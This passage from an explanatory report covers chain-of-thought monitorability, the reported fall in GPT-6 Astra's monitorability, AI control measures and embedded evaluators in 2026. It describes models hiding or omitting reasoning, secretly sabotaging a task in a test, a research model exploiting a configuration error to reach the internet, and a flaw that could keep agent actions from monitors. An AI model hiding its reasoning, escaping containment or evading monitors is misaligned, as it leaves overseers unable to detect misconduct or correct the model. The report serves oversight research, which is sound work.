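Neither reason guarantees that a model will write down the incriminating part of its reasoning. It might write out harmless-looking steps and do the rest internally, and some harmful actions need hardly any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring as an additional safeguard, not as proof that a model is safe.

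Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. If training rewards the chain of thought for looking acceptable, it may stop reflecting how the model decides. Even if the reward depends only on the final answer, a lot of reinforcement learning could make the text drift from ordinary English, and a penalty for length could lead the model to leave out important steps. Developers might also adopt designs that reason without words. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how well the chain of thought can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

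### How researchers measure monitorability

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can infer what a model did from the evidence available to the monitor. Many developers now use three kinds of test that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In the first, researchers add something to a question, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the addition influenced the model's answer. In the second, the model works on a problem with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In the third, the monitor predicts a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

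As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, the usual score is

(share of true cases that the monitor catches) × (share of other cases that it correctly clears).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. The monitor in the base-rate example scores 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94, close to the maximum, although it raises more than a thousand false alarms for each true one. A high score therefore means the evidence is informative, but a developer also needs to know how rare the misconduct is to judge whether the alarms are usable.

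In tests with hints, random variation can make a hint appear to change a model's answers when it does not. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes guarding against this by choosing the questions with one set of answers and scoring the monitor on another, so that the same chance results do not affect both. In these tests, Beam, a model from November 2026, matched a similar open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on identifying steps and on one test of cheating.

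Other measures need fewer resources. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade a model's chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Developers can use these grades to notice when the text is getting worse, but the grades don't test whether a monitor would catch misconduct.

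New designs have not always made models harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma with a version that refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one token at a time. The two were about equally easy to monitor. One reason may be that the new version still wrote its blocks in order, so its reasoning passed through readable text between blocks.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

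In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than earlier models'. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had co-written the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

Most of the fall came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes wrote nothing at all, and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the gap disappeared, though not in every test. Monitors that read everything also did worse on Astra at most lengths. Monitors that read only its actions did better, but part of this improvement came from a test in which Astra was told to hide something and did it poorly.

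OpenAI also tested how well models can control their chains of thought when a user asks them to, for example by writing only in lowercase. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can control its reasoning could in principle hide it. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports that across 12 models, the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the instruction and the test. Astra's greater control is therefore a warning that it could hide its reasoning, but not a measure of how much evidence monitors have lost.

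When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a task secretly, a specialised monitor that read the whole record caught nearly every successful attempt. The company's ordinary monitoring system sometimes failed to give such sabotage the top priority level, which would have alerted the security team at once. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may largely be limited to tasks Astra can do without written reasoning.

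That limit is less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier, because Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists a test of this ability as one requirement for basing a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) on monitoring a model's written reasoning.

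OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly train Astra's chain of thought directly, and it is still investigating why control increased. It released the model because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in most of the company's tests. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably no longer serve its present purpose. A sharp fall in one model is weak evidence for that timeline, but OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting misconduct if later models continue the trend.

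### Conduct and influence

A policy can gain influence without doing anything that conduct monitoring should flag. Suppose a bank lets an assistant draft 10% of its replies to customers in January, and staff rewrite most of them. By December it drafts 80%, and staff send nearly all of them unchanged. Each reply may be accurate and polite, but a small change to the assistant's policy would now affect far more customers.

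Developers and their customers could detect this kind of growth from aggregate records, including how many people use a system and for what, how often they act on its output without changing it, and what permissions they have given it. They could also learn from outages which work depends on a system, because that work stops when the system fails. The study of Claude conversations described earlier used aggregate records to find that the potential for disempowerment had risen over time.

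These figures show how much people use a system, but not how differently things would have gone without it. A staged release can help with that. Suppose a government gives a drafting assistant to 50 of its 100 benefits offices, chosen at random, and makes the others wait six months. In the first group, the share of claims refused rises from 20% to 26%. In the waiting group, it rises from 20% to 23%. The estimated effect of the assistant is

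(26 − 20) − (23 − 20) = 3 percentage points.

The extra refusals might be mistakes, or the assistant might be helping staff apply the rules correctly. Either way, the result shows that the assistant affects who gets benefits, which nobody could learn by checking its letters for misconduct.

A developer can also give two versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and compare what happens to each group. This is close to measuring influence as defined here, which is what would change if the policy were slightly different. But if both versions give the same bad advice, the comparison won't show the effect of that advice, even if everyone follows it. The developer could detect that effect only by including a group without the model.

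### Effects that comparisons miss

The benefits experiment would underestimate the assistant's effect if offices still waiting for it copied its letters, because some of the effect would appear in both groups. The same problem is much worse for a chatbot that millions of people use. People without access still read what it writes, work with people who use it, and compete with them for jobs, and once everyone has access, no comparison group is left.

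Small effects on many people are hard to detect even in a well-run trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in something that half of people do, researchers need about 40,000 people in each group. To detect a change of a tenth of a point, which amounts to half a million people among 500 million users, they need about 4 million in each group.

Trials also end too soon to show slow effects. Six months might be enough to see whether an assistant changes the number of refusals, but not whether new staff who have always used it can judge a claim themselves. By the time it's clear that they can't, the office may have no easy way to stop using the assistant.

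### Pauses and restricted access in 2026

Because nobody could measure such effects quickly, developers in 2026 mostly limited what their systems could reach. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra-based models that did not yet meet its new safeguards. It then released Astra to selected customers first, as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports, and limited the most sensitive security abilities to users it had vetted. When OpenAI tested requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% under the safeguards for approved defenders.

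Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after having teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restricted its networks further. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

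The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an outside pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A monitor's measured accuracy means little for actions that never reach it. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published in October.

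The repairs OpenAI described after the September pause were to networks, software and monitoring. They limit what a model can do while people understand it poorly, but eleven days was too short a time to explain how it works.

Governments did less to restrict developers directly. At the end of September, six American technology companies signed a White House document promising to monitor their systems and work with independent auditors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that these steps are voluntary. The US Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation into AI companies. Australia's plan to require incident reports would give its government better information, but it was not yet law.

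### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. They could study how training led to a behaviour and check whether the monitors work, instead of only testing a finished model.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

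Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, looks more independent. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that six METR researchers get company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can remove information in a few agreed categories from the researchers' reports but cannot block publication, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

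OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. For example, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

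Evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them were Korbak and Balesni, who had joined the company after leading the paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. They believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

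### Harm that comes too fast

Monitoring may come too late if the harm is quick or permanent. An agent that issues one command a second will issue 60 before a monitor with a one-minute delay can stop it, and ending the run does not undo them. Checking each action before it runs avoids this delay but slows the agent down, and it still fails if the monitor classifies a harmful action as safe.

Gradual release reduces the harm a model can do before people react. Suppose a model causes harm once in 100,000 runs, and its developer takes ten days to notice and withdraw it. At 100 million runs a day, we should expect 10,000 harmful runs in that time, compared with one at 10,000 runs a day.

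But the smaller release also gives less warning. There is about a 37% chance that no harmful run occurs in those ten days, and the developer might then expand access to a model with the same fault. Some behaviour appears only at scale, such as the message board that spread among OpenAI's agents. Gradual release works best for harm that is frequent enough to appear early and mild enough to repair. It cannot protect against harm that is catastrophic the first time it occurs, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them.

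Limits on customers' access also don't prevent a model from causing harm before release, as happened in the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches. For such models, a gradual release has to begin with the developer's own training and testing, with few permissions and working monitors from the start.
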